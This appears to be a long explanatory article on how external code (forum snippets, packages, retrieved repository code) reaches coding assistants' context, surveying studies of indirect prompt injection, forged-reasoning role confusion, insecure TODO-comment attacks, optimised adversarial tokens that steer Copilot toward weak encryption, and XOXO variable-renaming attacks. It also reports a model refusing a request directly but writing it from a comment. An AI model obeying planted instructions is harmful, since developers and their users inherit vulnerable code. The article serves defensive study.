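# How external code enters a developer's context: pasted snippets, installed packages and retrieval from public repositories

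## What is in a code model's context, and who wrote it?

External code is code, including its comments and documentation, written by someone outside a developer's project or organisation. Programmers have long relied on it, pasting answers from forums, installing packages (published units of reusable code) from public registries such as npm and PyPI, and copying whole repositories that strangers maintain. Many now also use a coding assistant, which gathers text from their project, sends it to a language model and shows them the result. The model's context is all the text it receives for one request, and external code can enter that context in several ways.

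A compiler discards comments, but a code model processes them along with everything else in its context, and a comment's wording can change the code the model writes next. Someone who gets a few lines into the context may therefore influence a program they have never had access to.

### From tokens to agents

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, describes a token as a small unit such as a word or a piece of a word. A model can typically take in or produce only a fixed maximum number of tokens in one request, and this limit is called the context window. A large project does not fit, so a person or a program has to choose what to include.

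A code model completes an unfinished program one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the tokens so far, draws one, appends it and repeats. *TPIA* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) represents the input as a sequence x₁ … xₘ and the output as the same sequence continued to xₙ. The input may mix code, comments, pseudocode and plain-language requests, and any of these can affect the continuation. *TPIA* is also an early paper to name copying, package installation and retrieval from public code as routes for an attacker.

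An assistant that only suggests code stops at this point, and the developer accepts or rejects the suggestion. A coding agent can also read files, run commands and install packages by itself, working in a loop. The application gives the model a list of tools and their descriptions, and the model writes a message calling one of them. A program then carries out the call and appends the result to the conversation, and the model runs again with the longer context. The loop stops when the model writes a message that ends its turn.

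The loop adds text to the context that the developer did not choose and may never look at. It also lets the model's output take effect before anyone has read it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has turned on automatic application of code, so changes appear directly in the editor. An agent also gets instructions from sources other than the person typing. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow rules, covers system prompts, tool descriptions, project files such as CLAUDE.md and the user's requests. According to the paper, all of these instructions must hold across many turns of work.

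### One prompt, several authors

Suppose a developer is building a web service that accepts image uploads. She has pasted in a helper function from a forum and installed a package that identifies image types, and her assistant searches public repositories for similar code. When she asks for the upload handler, the assistant might send the model the text below. The example and its package name are invented. The labels on the left show who wrote each line, but the model does not receive them.

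```
developer | Write the upload handler. Accept PNG and JPEG only.
developer |
developer | import os
developer | from flask import Flask, request
developer | app = Flask(__name__)
developer | FOLDER = "/srv/uploads"
developer |
forum     | def extension(name):
forum     |     # returns "" when the name has no dot
forum     |     return name.rsplit(".", 1)[1].lower() if "." in name else ""
          |
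package   | imgkind: reads an image's type from its first bytes.
package   | imgkind.detect(data) returns "png", "jpeg" or None.
package   | Always call detect() before writing a file to disk.
          |
public    | # Similar code: save an uploaded file
public    | def save(upload, folder):
public    |     upload.save(os.path.join(folder, upload.filename))
          |
developer | @app.route("/upload", methods=["POST"])
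developer | def upload():
```

Nobody in this example is malicious, but the prompt already contains an instruction from a stranger and a security weakness. The instruction, "Always call detect()", comes from the package's documentation and happens to be good advice. The weakness, which security engineers call path traversal, is in the retrieved function. It is carelessly written and saves the file under whatever name the client sent, so a crafted name could direct the file outside the intended folder.

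Who wrote a piece of text, and by which route it arrived, is its provenance. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, published this October, give the formal picture. They split the context into two regions that do not overlap. D holds what the developer wrote: her request, her instructions, her code. U, the untrusted region, holds pasted snippets, imported files, dependency code, retrieved examples and the output of other tools or models. The assistant then samples its completion from

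π(· | D ∪ U)

where π is the model's probability distribution over possible outputs, and everything after the bar is what that distribution depends on. The expression has D and U joined together, with no third term to record which token came from which. A trust boundary runs between the regions, and external text crosses it at the moment it enters the context. Munir and colleagues want a correct assistant to keep the boundary in force afterwards, by following directives from D and treating whatever is in U as information to reason about.

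The notation simplifies real contexts. A real context is an ordered sequence in which the two regions alternate, and authorship becomes less clear once the developer renames a variable in the forum's function. Provenance can also disappear well before the model is involved. When she pastes the helper into her file, the editor stores it as part of that file, and version control later attributes those lines to her. An assistant then cannot mark the passage as external, because every record lists it as the developer's own.

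### How a stranger's text comes to act as an instruction

Munir and colleagues say the model gives directives in D and U the same standing unless an external mechanism distinguishes between them. Without such a mechanism, an attacker can use indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will process while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in his CV that orders the model to approve him. The model treats that line as a command, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

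Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written application passes them on to be run. Parameterised queries fixed this by setting the command in advance, so the database engine can never interpret the user's input as part of it. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent place to apply such a fix, because all it does is predict the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

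Some mechanisms do distinguish between sources of text, but how well they work is disputed. Most chat models receive text in blocks tagged with a role, such as system, user or tool, and developers train the models to rank instructions by role. OpenAI reports that this training makes models more robust to injections in tool outputs. However, OpenAI's specification describes the user role as a catch-all for data as well as the user's input, so a pasted snippet may arrive under the same tag as the request. A model may also disregard the tags altogether.

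Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested that second possibility by wrapping identical stretches of neutral web text in different role tags and training a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as coming from the user, so the classifier was responding to style rather than tags. Style also affected the models' behaviour. Attacks that used forged reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% when the same argument was rephrased in a different style. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which were OpenAI's GPT-5 family and some contemporaries,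 so the mechanism is a better guide to current models than the rates are.

Models vary widely in how often they resist planted instructions. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, planted instructions in tool outputs and measured how often each of 32 model configurations kept to the user's task. In the coding scenarios, the planted text was in a repository's README. The average was 69.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, GPT 5.4 scored 97.2% and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%. A detailed warning about prompt injection in the system prompt raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2%. It raised Grok 4.20's score from 31.0% to 88.9% but had no effect on Qwen's. These attacks came from fixed templates, so a perfect score shows only that the model withstood those templates. Some attacks still succeed when the attacker can try again. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting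 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on another benchmark, attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT 5.6 Sol.

In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models resisted unauthorised tool actions 77.7% of the time, but they resisted instructions to change the format or language of the answer only 49.8% of the time. This matters for code because an attacker can get a flaw into the upload handler by changing the answer slightly, without any forbidden action, which looks more like the formatting instructions that models often followed. That is an inference from formatting tests, and a model might well resist an instruction to weaken a security check more often than one to change the language.

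*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes building the distinction into the model by attaching a label of origin to the text and carrying it through every stage of the model's computation. The label limits how much text from one source can influence the processing of text from another. The application has to supply the labels, and it would mislabel the helper function copied from a forum into the developer's own file.

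An assistant cannot simply ignore all instructions in U. Under OpenAI's rules, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default. But under the same rules, a coding assistant that is implementing a feature should act on AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments, because the user has implicitly delegated authority to them. The model has to determine which instructions the user would want followed. For example, an AGENTS.md file in the current directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder. Munir and colleagues' rule separating directives from data is therefore stricter than what developers ask of these products, and much of the attacker's opportunity comes from that difference.

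### Three footholds

Obeying a planted instruction is only one way for external code to do harm. The first thing that an attacker gains on a route is his foothold, and it takes one of three forms:

- Code that runs: a package's install script sends the developer's access keys to a stranger's server.
- Code the model imitates: the model writes the upload handler on the pattern of the retrieved function and copies its path traversal flaw.
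- Text the model obeys: the forum helper carries a comment with an instruction to skip the file-type check, and the model leaves the check out.

Insecure code and instructions to write it call for different defences. Munir and colleagues describe insecure code in an external artefact as passive. The flaw is in the file, so a scanner or a reviewer has a chance of finding it. A comment with an instruction to write insecure code contains no flaw. The vulnerable lines exist only once the model writes them, inside the developer's own project and under her name. Imitation also differs in needing no attacker. The author of the careless save function meant no harm, but an attacker could publish exactly the same lines.

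### From arrival to harm

For text that works through a model, several things have to go right for the attacker, one after another:

chance of harm = chance the code arrives × chance it is selected into the context × chance the model follows it × chance the developer accepts the result

Here, "follows" includes imitation as well as obedience. Each factor is conditional on the one before it. The table uses the forum helper with its planted comment as an example, and all the numbers are invented.

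| Factor | What has to happen | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | A developer building an upload service pastes the helper | 2% |
| Selection | The helper is in the context when she asks for the handler | 50% |
| Following | The model leaves out the file-type check | 40% |
| Acceptance | She keeps the code | 25% |

The product is 0.1%, or ten in every 10,000 such developers. If the developer uses an agent that applies its changes without review, acceptance rises to 100% and the product rises to 0.4%.

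The conditions are easy to forget when the numbers come from separate studies. The acceptance figure has to be the share of developers who keep this flawed handler after pasting this helper, not the general rate at which programmers accept suggestions. People who paste code without reading it probably also accept suggested code without reading it. If so, multiplying two population averages gives too low an answer.

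The product also covers only a single request, while a pasted helper stays in the project. Once the helper is there, the invented figures give a 5% chance of harm per request, or 64% over twenty independent requests. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance would grow more slowly. For GPT 5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would imply about 38% within fifteen independent attempts, but Schneier on Security gives 20.0%.

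Most measurements so far cover only whether the model follows the planted text. McCauley and colleagues built each task so that completing it meant opening the file with the injection. Munir and colleagues included insecure comments in the context from the start, and they say they did not measure how likely such an artefact is to arrive, get past the developer and reach a deployed product. If those steps are unlikely, the overall risk could be small even though models often follow the text.

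This arithmetic doesn't apply to an install script. The package manager runs the script during installation, before a model has processed any of the package or made a suggestion the developer could reject, so the attacker only needs the package to arrive. At the invented 2%, the script is therefore twenty times as likely to do harm as the comment.

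## What can a pasted snippet bring with it?

Programmers pasted insecure code from the web for years before coding assistants existed, and some of the best early measurements come from studies of Android developers. In a magazine article on work first presented in 2016, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe a survey of 295 developers with apps in the Google Play store. These developers usually looked for help through search engines and on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Most of those who looked up encryption or security certificates said they did so much as they would for any other programming problem.

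The same team then ran a laboratory study with 54 Android developers, most of them students. They asked each developer to make four additions to a location-tracking app, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One group could consult only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third only two books, and the rest anything they liked. Every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked, and the researchers had checked that a secure one was available in each source. The instructions did not mention security. In one task, the app had to connect to a server whose security certificate named a different domain. The quick fix is to accept any certificate, which lets an attacker on the network pose as the server.

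| Permitted source | Tasks with working code | Share of working code that was secure | Tasks with code both working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 51.4% | 35% |
| Official documentation | 40% | 85.7% | 35% |
| Books | 66% | 73.0% | 48% |
| Free choice | 52% | 65.5% | 34% |

The last column and the 52% for free choice are calculated from the counts that Acar and colleagues give. The Stack Overflow group had the lowest share of working code that was secure, which is the result the researchers stress. But the Stack Overflow and documentation groups each produced 18 secure solutions in about 52 attempts. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 insecure ones, compared with three in the documentation group. With only about 13 people in each group, this is suggestive at best, but it looks as if Stack Overflow mostly helped people finish tasks they would otherwise have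 failed, and the code they wrote for those tasks was insecure. That is worse for users than a failed task, because code that runs is more likely to be released.

Participants who were free to choose their sources read a good deal of official documentation, then often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as the time limit approached. The 14 professional programmers in the sample wrote working code slightly more often than the others, but their code was no more secure. *You Get Where You're Looking for* reports that, of the 139 Stack Overflow threads participants opened during the experiment, 25% helped with the task and 17% contained secure code.

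### One snippet in 180,388 apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) looked for the same habit in finished software. They collected the 3,834 distinct Android snippets on Stack Overflow that called a security library. Reviewers labelled 1,360 of these by hand as secure or insecure, and the team trained a classifier on the labels. It classified 1,161 of the full set (about 30%) as insecure. The team then converted each snippet into a graph of how its statements depend on one another and searched 1,305,820 free Android apps for matching graphs.

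The study found security-related snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure snippet. Most had the same one, which replaces Android's certificate check with code that accepts any certificate. This shortcut, which also tempted people in the laboratory, appeared in 180,388 apps, or 13.8% of the total. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 3.4%. The study is therefore strong evidence that one insecure snippet can spread very widely, but weaker evidence that many apps contain varied insecure code from forums.

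It is less certain that the code came from Stack Overflow. Far more apps matched a snippet from a question (198,347) than one from an answer (40,786). Developers may have copied code that someone had posted because they were having trouble with it, or the askers and the app developers may have taken it from the same source elsewhere. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a third site, but they think Stack Overflow is the likely source, partly because snippets with more views appeared in more apps.

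They also found that insecure snippets with security warnings in the comments below them appeared in more apps than those without. A popular snippet probably attracts both copiers and critics, and a warning may be posted long after the snippet was copied, so this finding doesn't necessarily mean that developers ignore warnings.

A pasted snippet can contain a vulnerability that goes unfixed on Stack Overflow for years. Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, compared the edit histories of 1.5 million Stack Overflow snippets with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. They found 2,405 outdated snippet versions in 2,109 projects, and in 43 projects the old version lacked a fix for a bug or vulnerability. In those 43, an average of 1,060 days passed between a developer committing the insecure snippet and anyone posting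 a warning on Stack Overflow. The fix took another 296 days on average. Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search project, added an XML-handling snippet in January 2012 whose vulnerability was not fixed on Stack Overflow until March 2021.

A developer who installs a package can learn of new releases through the package manager. A pasted snippet has no such link to its original post, and Jallow and colleagues note that developers seldom record the source. Still, they found flawed snippets in 43 of 2,109 projects, or about 2%. The true figure is probably higher, since their method could find only flaws that someone had noticed and fixed on Stack Overflow.

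All of these figures also become outdated. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six earlier studies on newer Stack Overflow data and got significantly different results for four of them. The two that held up both concern the misuse of Java's cryptographic functions, and one is the 2017 study of Android apps. Search engines may have helped keep such code in circulation. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that Google placed insecure cryptographic examples among its top results and that users clicked on these examples more often.

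### Pasting from an assistant

Developers can now ask a model for a snippet instead of searching a forum. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects security-sensitive code in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. In their study, 44 professional developers each completed one Java task with GitHub Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, and another without any AI tool. One task was to open an encrypted connection, where certificate checks were again one of the pitfalls. The other was to get a user's permission to read a Gmail inbox. Participants could use the web for both tasks, so the study compares the web alone with the web plus an assistant. They also knew that the researchers would judge security.

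Copilot made participants more likely to produce working code but did not significantly improve its security. Only two participants mentioned security in their prompts, and many believed that their insecure code was secure. When the researchers later prompted Copilot specifically about security, it avoided some of the mistakes but not all. As in the Android laboratory study, help with getting code to run did not make the code more secure. In that earlier study, however, the Stack Overflow group's code was significantly less secure than the documentation group's, whereas Mousavi and colleagues report no such loss with Copilot.

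The earlier user studies they review had mixed results. In one, 47 students and professionals wrote less secure code with an assistant and overestimated its security, while in another, Copilot improved security only on harder problems. Most of this research, including the 2026 experiment, used models well behind current ones. None of it isolates the effect of pasting, because Copilot users accept completions inside the editor as well as copying code from a chat window.

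### Comments and invisible characters

A snippet has the same flaws whether it came from a forum or a chatbot. When the developer later works on the file with an assistant, the model also receives the snippet's comments and message strings.

Some of that text may be invisible. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no visible form, such as zero-width spaces and a set of "tag" characters that parallels the Latin alphabet. Someone could write an English sentence in tag characters, and many editors would display nothing. Unicode also has direction controls, intended for mixing scripts such as Arabic and English, which can make an editor show characters in a different order from the one in the file.

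When a developer copies a snippet from a web page, invisible characters can come with it, and her editor saves them in the file. A compiler skips them inside a comment, but an assistant sends them to the model as stored, so they reach the tokeniser unless an earlier step removes them. They may not influence the model, depending on how the tokeniser splits them and what was in the training data. Reading the code carefully will not reveal them, but a program can easily find them by listing every character outside the set a project normally uses. It cannot simply delete them all, because some emoji and some languages need zero-width characters. Hidden text in a GitHub issue presents the same difficulty.

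### What *Hidden in the Comments* measured

Munir and colleagues studied visible comments by writing 700 unfinished request handlers in Flask, a Python framework for web applications. In each one, data from a visitor can reach a sensitive operation such as a database query or a file path. A comment marked TODO, INSTRUCTION or TASK describes insecure code to fill the gap. The tasks cover ten classes of weakness, including SQL injection, path traversal and cross-site scripting, in which a page runs an attacker's script in a visitor's browser. For comparison, they used 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments. Each model produced one completion per task, always choosing the most probable next token.

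Five detectors then examined every completion. They included Bandit (a standard security scanner for Python), taint analysis (which traces a visitor's data through the code), and a small language model used as a judge. A completion counted as vulnerable if any detector reported a weakness of medium severity or worse.

All ten models had open weights and between 3 and 13 billion parameters. They produced vulnerable code in 77.4% to 92.3% of the attack tasks and 1.7% to 5.1% of the ordinary tasks. Between 86.2% and 91.0% of the vulnerable outputs from the attack tasks were of high or critical severity.

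Munir and colleagues summarise the gap in two ways. If V is a model's share of vulnerable outputs, then

shift = V(attack) − V(ordinary)

ratio = V(attack) / V(ordinary)

The ratios range from 17 to 49, but most of that variation comes from their small denominators. Granite-4.0-H-Micro rose from 1.7% to 84.1%, a ratio of 49, and StarCoder2-Instruct rose from 5.1% to 88.6%, a ratio of 17. The increases were almost the same, at 82.4 and 83.5 percentage points.

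Larger models did no better within this range. CodeLlama, the largest at 13 billion parameters, had a rate of 77.6%, and StarCoderBase, with about half as many, had 77.4%. The highest rate came from a model with 3 billion. The effect of instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to carry out requests, is easiest to judge from three pairs of models that differ in little else:

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After | Reduction in points |
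|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 87.7% | 85.0% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 88.4% | 84.7% | 3.7 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro, 3B | 92.3% | 84.1% | 8.1 |

Granite's improvement is probably real, since its confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 11.0 points, but the tuned model still wrote vulnerable code in five out of six cases. The untuned models in these pairs were at least as likely to write what the comment described, which is evidence against the idea that instruction tuning causes the problem by making models too obedient.

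The detectors may have been looking for exactly the patterns that the comments requested. Without the detector based on handwritten patterns, the attack rates fell substantially, to about 62–79% for eight models and 46–54% for the other two. These rates are still far above those for ordinary tasks.

The researchers also tested whether a team could catch the vulnerable code by screening a model's output:

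| Screen | Vulnerable outputs flagged | Missed | Missed, with the screen excluded from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 21.4% | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Taint analysis | 32.1% | 67.9% | 68.6% |
| Language model as judge | 71.0% | 29.0% | 32.1% |
| All three | 78.4% | 21.6% | 25.5% |

The last column gives a stricter count because each screen also belonged to the panel that decided which outputs were vulnerable, so its results were partly being checked against its own judgments. On that count, the best single screen missed about a third. Even with all three screens, roughly 18% of attack completions would have been vulnerable and unflagged, given an average attack rate of about 85%. These figures also leave out false alarms, so a screen that flagged every completion would get a perfect score even though no team would keep using it.

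### Is the comment to blame?

Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot show that a planted comment makes a model 17 to 49 times as likely to write vulnerable code. Every attack task is a web handler in which a visitor's data reaches something dangerous, while most of the ordinary tasks offer little opportunity for a vulnerability. Part of the gap in vulnerability rates between the two sets of tasks would therefore remain even if all the comments were harmless.

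A cleaner experiment would use the same unfinished code twice and change only the comment. The researchers had no matched set of tasks for this. They add that their detectors would often flag both versions, because in some tasks the surrounding code already contains the exploitable pattern. That is a fair reason to want a better detector, but it also implies that the comment can't explain every vulnerable output in the attack condition.

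I would be more concerned about the request itself.

The prompt tells the model to complete every part of the code marked with a TODO comment, so a model that ignored the insecure comment would be disobeying the developer. In one published example, the handler already takes the name of a program from the visitor's request, and the comment asks for code that runs that program. Almost any completion that follows the comment is vulnerable, and a developer who had written the comment herself would have got the same result.

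In the attack the researchers warn about, however, the comment conflicts with the developer's request, as when the forum helper's comment in the upload example is about skipping the file-type check. *Hidden in the Comments* doesn't measure how often a model would follow the comment over the request. In a supplementary test, moving the comment to the top or bottom of the file made little difference for two models, but the prompt still directed them to the comment.

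The choice of models also limits the findings, because the researchers tested no frontier model and no finished product, which might add its own system prompt or filter suggestions. They give one example from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but left it out of their measurements. On 15 July 2026 the model refused a direct request to let users set their own administrative attributes, then wrote the code when the same request appeared as a TODO comment. Larger models would probably vary much more than these ten, as they did in McCauley and colleagues' tests of planted instructions.

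The study shows that small open models will write dangerous code when a comment describes it and the developer's request points to that comment. This could happen, for instance, when someone pastes a template full of TODOs and asks an assistant to finish it. The risk is narrower than if any comment in the context could control the output.

### Short text found by optimisation

An older experiment did include comments unrelated to the developer's request. Yang and colleagues published their attack in 2024 as TPIA and later renamed it ShadowCode. They used a computer search to find text short and meaningless enough for a developer to overlook.

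The attacker first decides what the model should write and where. One of their examples is a call that sets up encryption, which the attacker wants the model to complete with ECB, an outdated mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible. Let X be the surrounding code, T the code that the attacker wants and P the text to be planted. In simplified form, the search looks for

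P* = arg max Pr(T | X, P)

which is the text that makes the unwanted code most probable. The attacker doesn't know the victim's X, so the search uses samples of unrelated code in its place. It also needs the model's internal weights to work out which changes to P would help, and for this reason the attacker must have an open model to search with. For the models in the study, the search took up to three hours on one graphics card.

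The result is about 12 tokens of broken words, usually in a comment. It doesn't change the program's behaviour, so a scanner looking for malicious code has nothing to find. A person might well notice it, since Yang and colleagues admit that it doesn't read naturally, but would have trouble working out its purpose.

They tried 13 goals in up to three languages (Python, Java and C/C++), which made 31 cases. The goals included weak encryption, an obsolete protocol for secure connections, a command that deletes files and ten well-known types of vulnerability. An attempt succeeded only if the model wrote valid code equivalent to the attacker's, in the intended place. This is a stricter test than counting any weakness of medium severity. Average success rates on the open models were:

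| Model | No attack | Handwritten instruction | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma, 2B | 12.2% | 18.3% | 82.0% |
| CodeGemma, 7B | 8.4% | 26.2% | 86.6% |
| CodeGeeX2, 6B | 15.0% | 11.2% | 84.9% |

The handwritten instructions, which the researchers kept under 30 tokens, barely worked. On CodeGeeX2, the unwanted code appeared less often with them than without. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir and colleagues got models of similar size to write vulnerable code in at least 77% of cases. The two studies used different models and definitions of success, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if much of the later result came from making the comment the model's task.

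Yang and colleagues then took text they had optimised on CodeGeeX2 and tested it by hand on 620 completion tasks in two commercial products. One was the CodeGeeX assistant, which used some version of the same model family. The other was GitHub Copilot, which at the time ran on OpenAI's Codex, a closed model that they assumed the attacker knew nothing about.

| Language | CodeGeeX | GitHub Copilot |
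|---|---|---|
| Python | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| C/C++ | 80.4% | 67.7% |
| Java | 71.7% | 74.4% |

The success rates of over 90% given in the paper's abstract for both products hold only for Python. The attack worked on Copilot even though the attacker's open model came from a different family, so the two models do not have to share one. A close match helped noticeably in C/C++ but not at all in Java. The open model must still be similar enough to the target for the text to work on both, and an attacker without access to the target cannot directly check this in advance. The tasks were short, self-contained exercises. On the open models, success was lower for the dataset with longer and more complicated code, so a large project might have been harder to attack.

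These rates are for 2024 models and shouldn't be applied to current ones. Newer studies by Munir and colleagues, who tested ten models including the Granite 4.0 family, and by McCauley and colleagues, who tested several frontier models, both used instructions in readable language. A model that resists those may not resist optimised text, because a model trained to recognise a stranger's instructions may not recognise 12 tokens of broken words as an instruction. Alternatively, newer models may be less sensitive to such fragments, in which case text that an attacker optimised on an old open model would have little effect.

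Removing comments from pasted code would not stop an attack placed elsewhere in the code. When the researchers moved the text to the value of a variable, the attack succeeded 90.1% of the time in Python, 78.6% in Java and 67.5% in C/C++, 6 to 8 points lower than in a comment. In a message that the program prints, its success rate fell by 9 to 15 points. A tool that stripped every comment would leave both the variable and the message in place, and could not safely delete them without knowing whether the program needed them. Deleting characters at random weakened the attack only gradually, and it still worked fairly well with half of them gone.

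## How does an assistant choose files, and how can an attacker use that?

A file on disk does not affect a model until an assistant includes part of it in a request. Which files the assistant selects depends on the product and, increasingly, on searches that the model initiates.

### From the cursor to the whole project

The simplest method takes the text around the cursor. In early 2024, GitHub said that its Copilot assistant completed code by starting with the lines just before and after the cursor, then adding information from other files open in the editor. GitHub (2023) had already advised developers to open relevant files for this reason. A file that a developer had opened for another purpose could therefore also contribute text.

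If the code under the cursor uses something defined in another file, an assistant can also look up the definition and add it to the context, which then includes text from whoever wrote the definition. GitHub's *Understanding Copilot Context* gives the example of an interface, which lists the functions a piece of code must provide. Copilot uses the interface's definition to suggest functions with the right parameters and return values.

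A semantic index finds code by meaning. Typically, a program splits the project into pieces in advance and converts each into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the developer's question in the same way and returns the pieces whose numbers are closest. A search for "authentication" can find a function called `check_login`.

A coding agent combines these methods and chooses its own searches. Microsoft's *How Copilot understands your workspace* gives the example of a request to add error handling to a payment service. The agent might search the index for payment code, search the text for existing error handling, trace where the project calls the payment functions, look for related tests and settings, and then read the files it finds. Each result can lead to another search. In a small project, the agent may read everything. Anthropic's *How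 Claude Code works* describes a similar loop for the company's coding agent.

Microsoft's *Understand context in AI agents* lists several other sources, including the conversation so far, any text the developer has selected and the project's instruction files. Copilot's agents can also search other GitHub repositories.

An attacker can easily get a line to the model through text search by including a word that agents are likely to search for. In Copilot, every matching line becomes part of the conversation, even if the agent never opens the file. Claude Code's text search returns only file names by default, so the model has to take a further step to get the line itself.

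### Are installed packages included?

JavaScript projects keep installed packages in the `node_modules` folder, which often holds much more code than the project itself. Developers normally list this folder in `.gitignore`, a file of paths for version control to ignore. Many assistants reuse that list, so their indexes usually exclude installed packages by default. Other tools in the same products may still access those packages.

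In VS Code, Copilot's index and text searches skip anything listed in `.gitignore`. This exclusion does not apply if the developer has an ignored file open or has selected text in it. When a text search finds nothing, the agent receives a hint that an exclusion may be the reason. Microsoft gives the example of an agent investigating a package in `node_modules`.

How Claude Code chooses files depends on the tool it uses, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. Grep searches file contents and skips ignored files unless the model names one directly. Glob finds files by name, including ignored ones. Read opens any path the model supplies and doesn't need the developer's permission for files in the project folder. An agent can therefore find and read a package's source code without anyone asking it to.

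It is less clear how Cursor treats files listed in `.gitignore`. In a spring forum thread, *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore* (2026), its staff explained that `.gitignore` applied only to indexing. The agent and the autocomplete could still read ignored files unless the developer listed them in `.cursorignore`. In May, FrankieSimon (2026) complained in *Security Issue* that the documentation gave the opposite impression, and staff promised to clarify it. That month, Cursor's *Ignore files* stated that indexing skipped these files, but by September Cursor had changed the wording to "excluded from AI context". The product may have changed too, or only its description. Even `.cursorignore` does not reliably stop an agent from reading a file through a terminal command.

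Two other products also use a list to set which folders are left out by default. Cognition's *Devin Desktop Ignore* names `node_modules` among the folders that the product does not index. Augment Code's *Index your workspace* explains how to add the folder back so that the assistant has information about a project's packages. If a team has copied a third-party library into its own repository, `.gitignore` will not normally list it, so an assistant will treat the library like the team's own code.

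### Two programs that behave alike

Once an attacker's code is in the context, it doesn't need to contain an instruction or a flaw. An ordinary change of name can alter what the model writes next. In this invented example, the two versions differ only in the name of one variable:

```
# Version A
def order_total(order):
    amounts = [line.price for line in order]
    return sum(amounts)

# Version B
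def order_total(order):
    pence = [line.price for line in order]
    return sum(pence)
```

Both versions return the same total for every order. Suppose the developer then asks for a function that displays the total in pounds. A model might display the number unchanged after version A, but divide it by 100 after version B because the name suggests that prices are in pence. If prices are in pounds, customers will see a hundredth of the correct total.

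A test would not catch the renaming, because it runs the function and compares the result with the expected one, and renaming doesn't change the result. A program analyser would also miss it, because it traces how data moves through the code, which stays the same. Neither tool checks what a language model would write after processing the file.

A new name can also change the output without being misleading. Suppose a model always picks the most probable token, and at some point the token that starts a security check has a probability of 51% and one that skips it has 49%. If a different name elsewhere in the context moves two points from the first token to the second, the model skips the check and writes the rest of the function accordingly.

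### A renamed setting in Copilot

Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2026) turned this sensitivity into an attack in *XOXO*, short for cross-origin context poisoning. They first posted the paper in March 2025 and published it in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

The attacker in this scenario is a contributor who can commit changes to a shared project. He intercepts the traffic of his own copy of the assistant to learn which code it selects and how it arranges the prompt. From the issue tracker or a feature request, he works out what a colleague will soon write. He then tries renamings on his own machine until one makes the assistant produce a flaw, and commits the renamed code. The colleague receives it with her next update.

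Štorek and colleagues demonstrated this on a web application built with Django, a Python framework. The task was to let visitors search a list of questions. With the original code, Copilot used Django's own protection against SQL injection. After the attacker renamed a setting from `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES`, Copilot put the visitor's text into a database query without cleaning it. This happened consistently over several sessions, and also when the researchers moved the setting to another file and imported it.

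GitHub had launched a filter for vulnerable Copilot suggestions in February 2023, but it did not stop the attack. The researchers reported the problem to GitHub, and their later tests suggest that this particular attack no longer works. The project was also a favourable target because the setting's original name already suggested the riskier method. A "raw" query is one that a programmer writes by hand.

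### How the search works

The researchers wrote a program that searches for such edits automatically by sending prompts to the model and examining the replies. It doesn't need the model's internal weights, unlike the search that Yang and colleagues used for their broken words.

The program first tries single renamings, with new names drawn from public Python code. If none of them produces a failure, it combines several, starting with those that most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. For an answer of n tokens, the measure of confidence is

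confidence = (1/n) × Σ log Pr(yₜ | context, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is the average log probability of each token given everything before it. The combinations help because two renamings that each lower confidence tend to lower it further together. Štorek and colleagues found strong statistical support for this tendency in the open models they tested.

The guided search was at most 8.8 percentage points better on the two sets of tasks that measured ordinary bugs. Claude's interface doesn't supply the probabilities the program needs, so the researchers could test Claude only with single, unguided renamings. These caused bugs in more than 90% of the tasks Claude had previously solved.

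### What the experiments found

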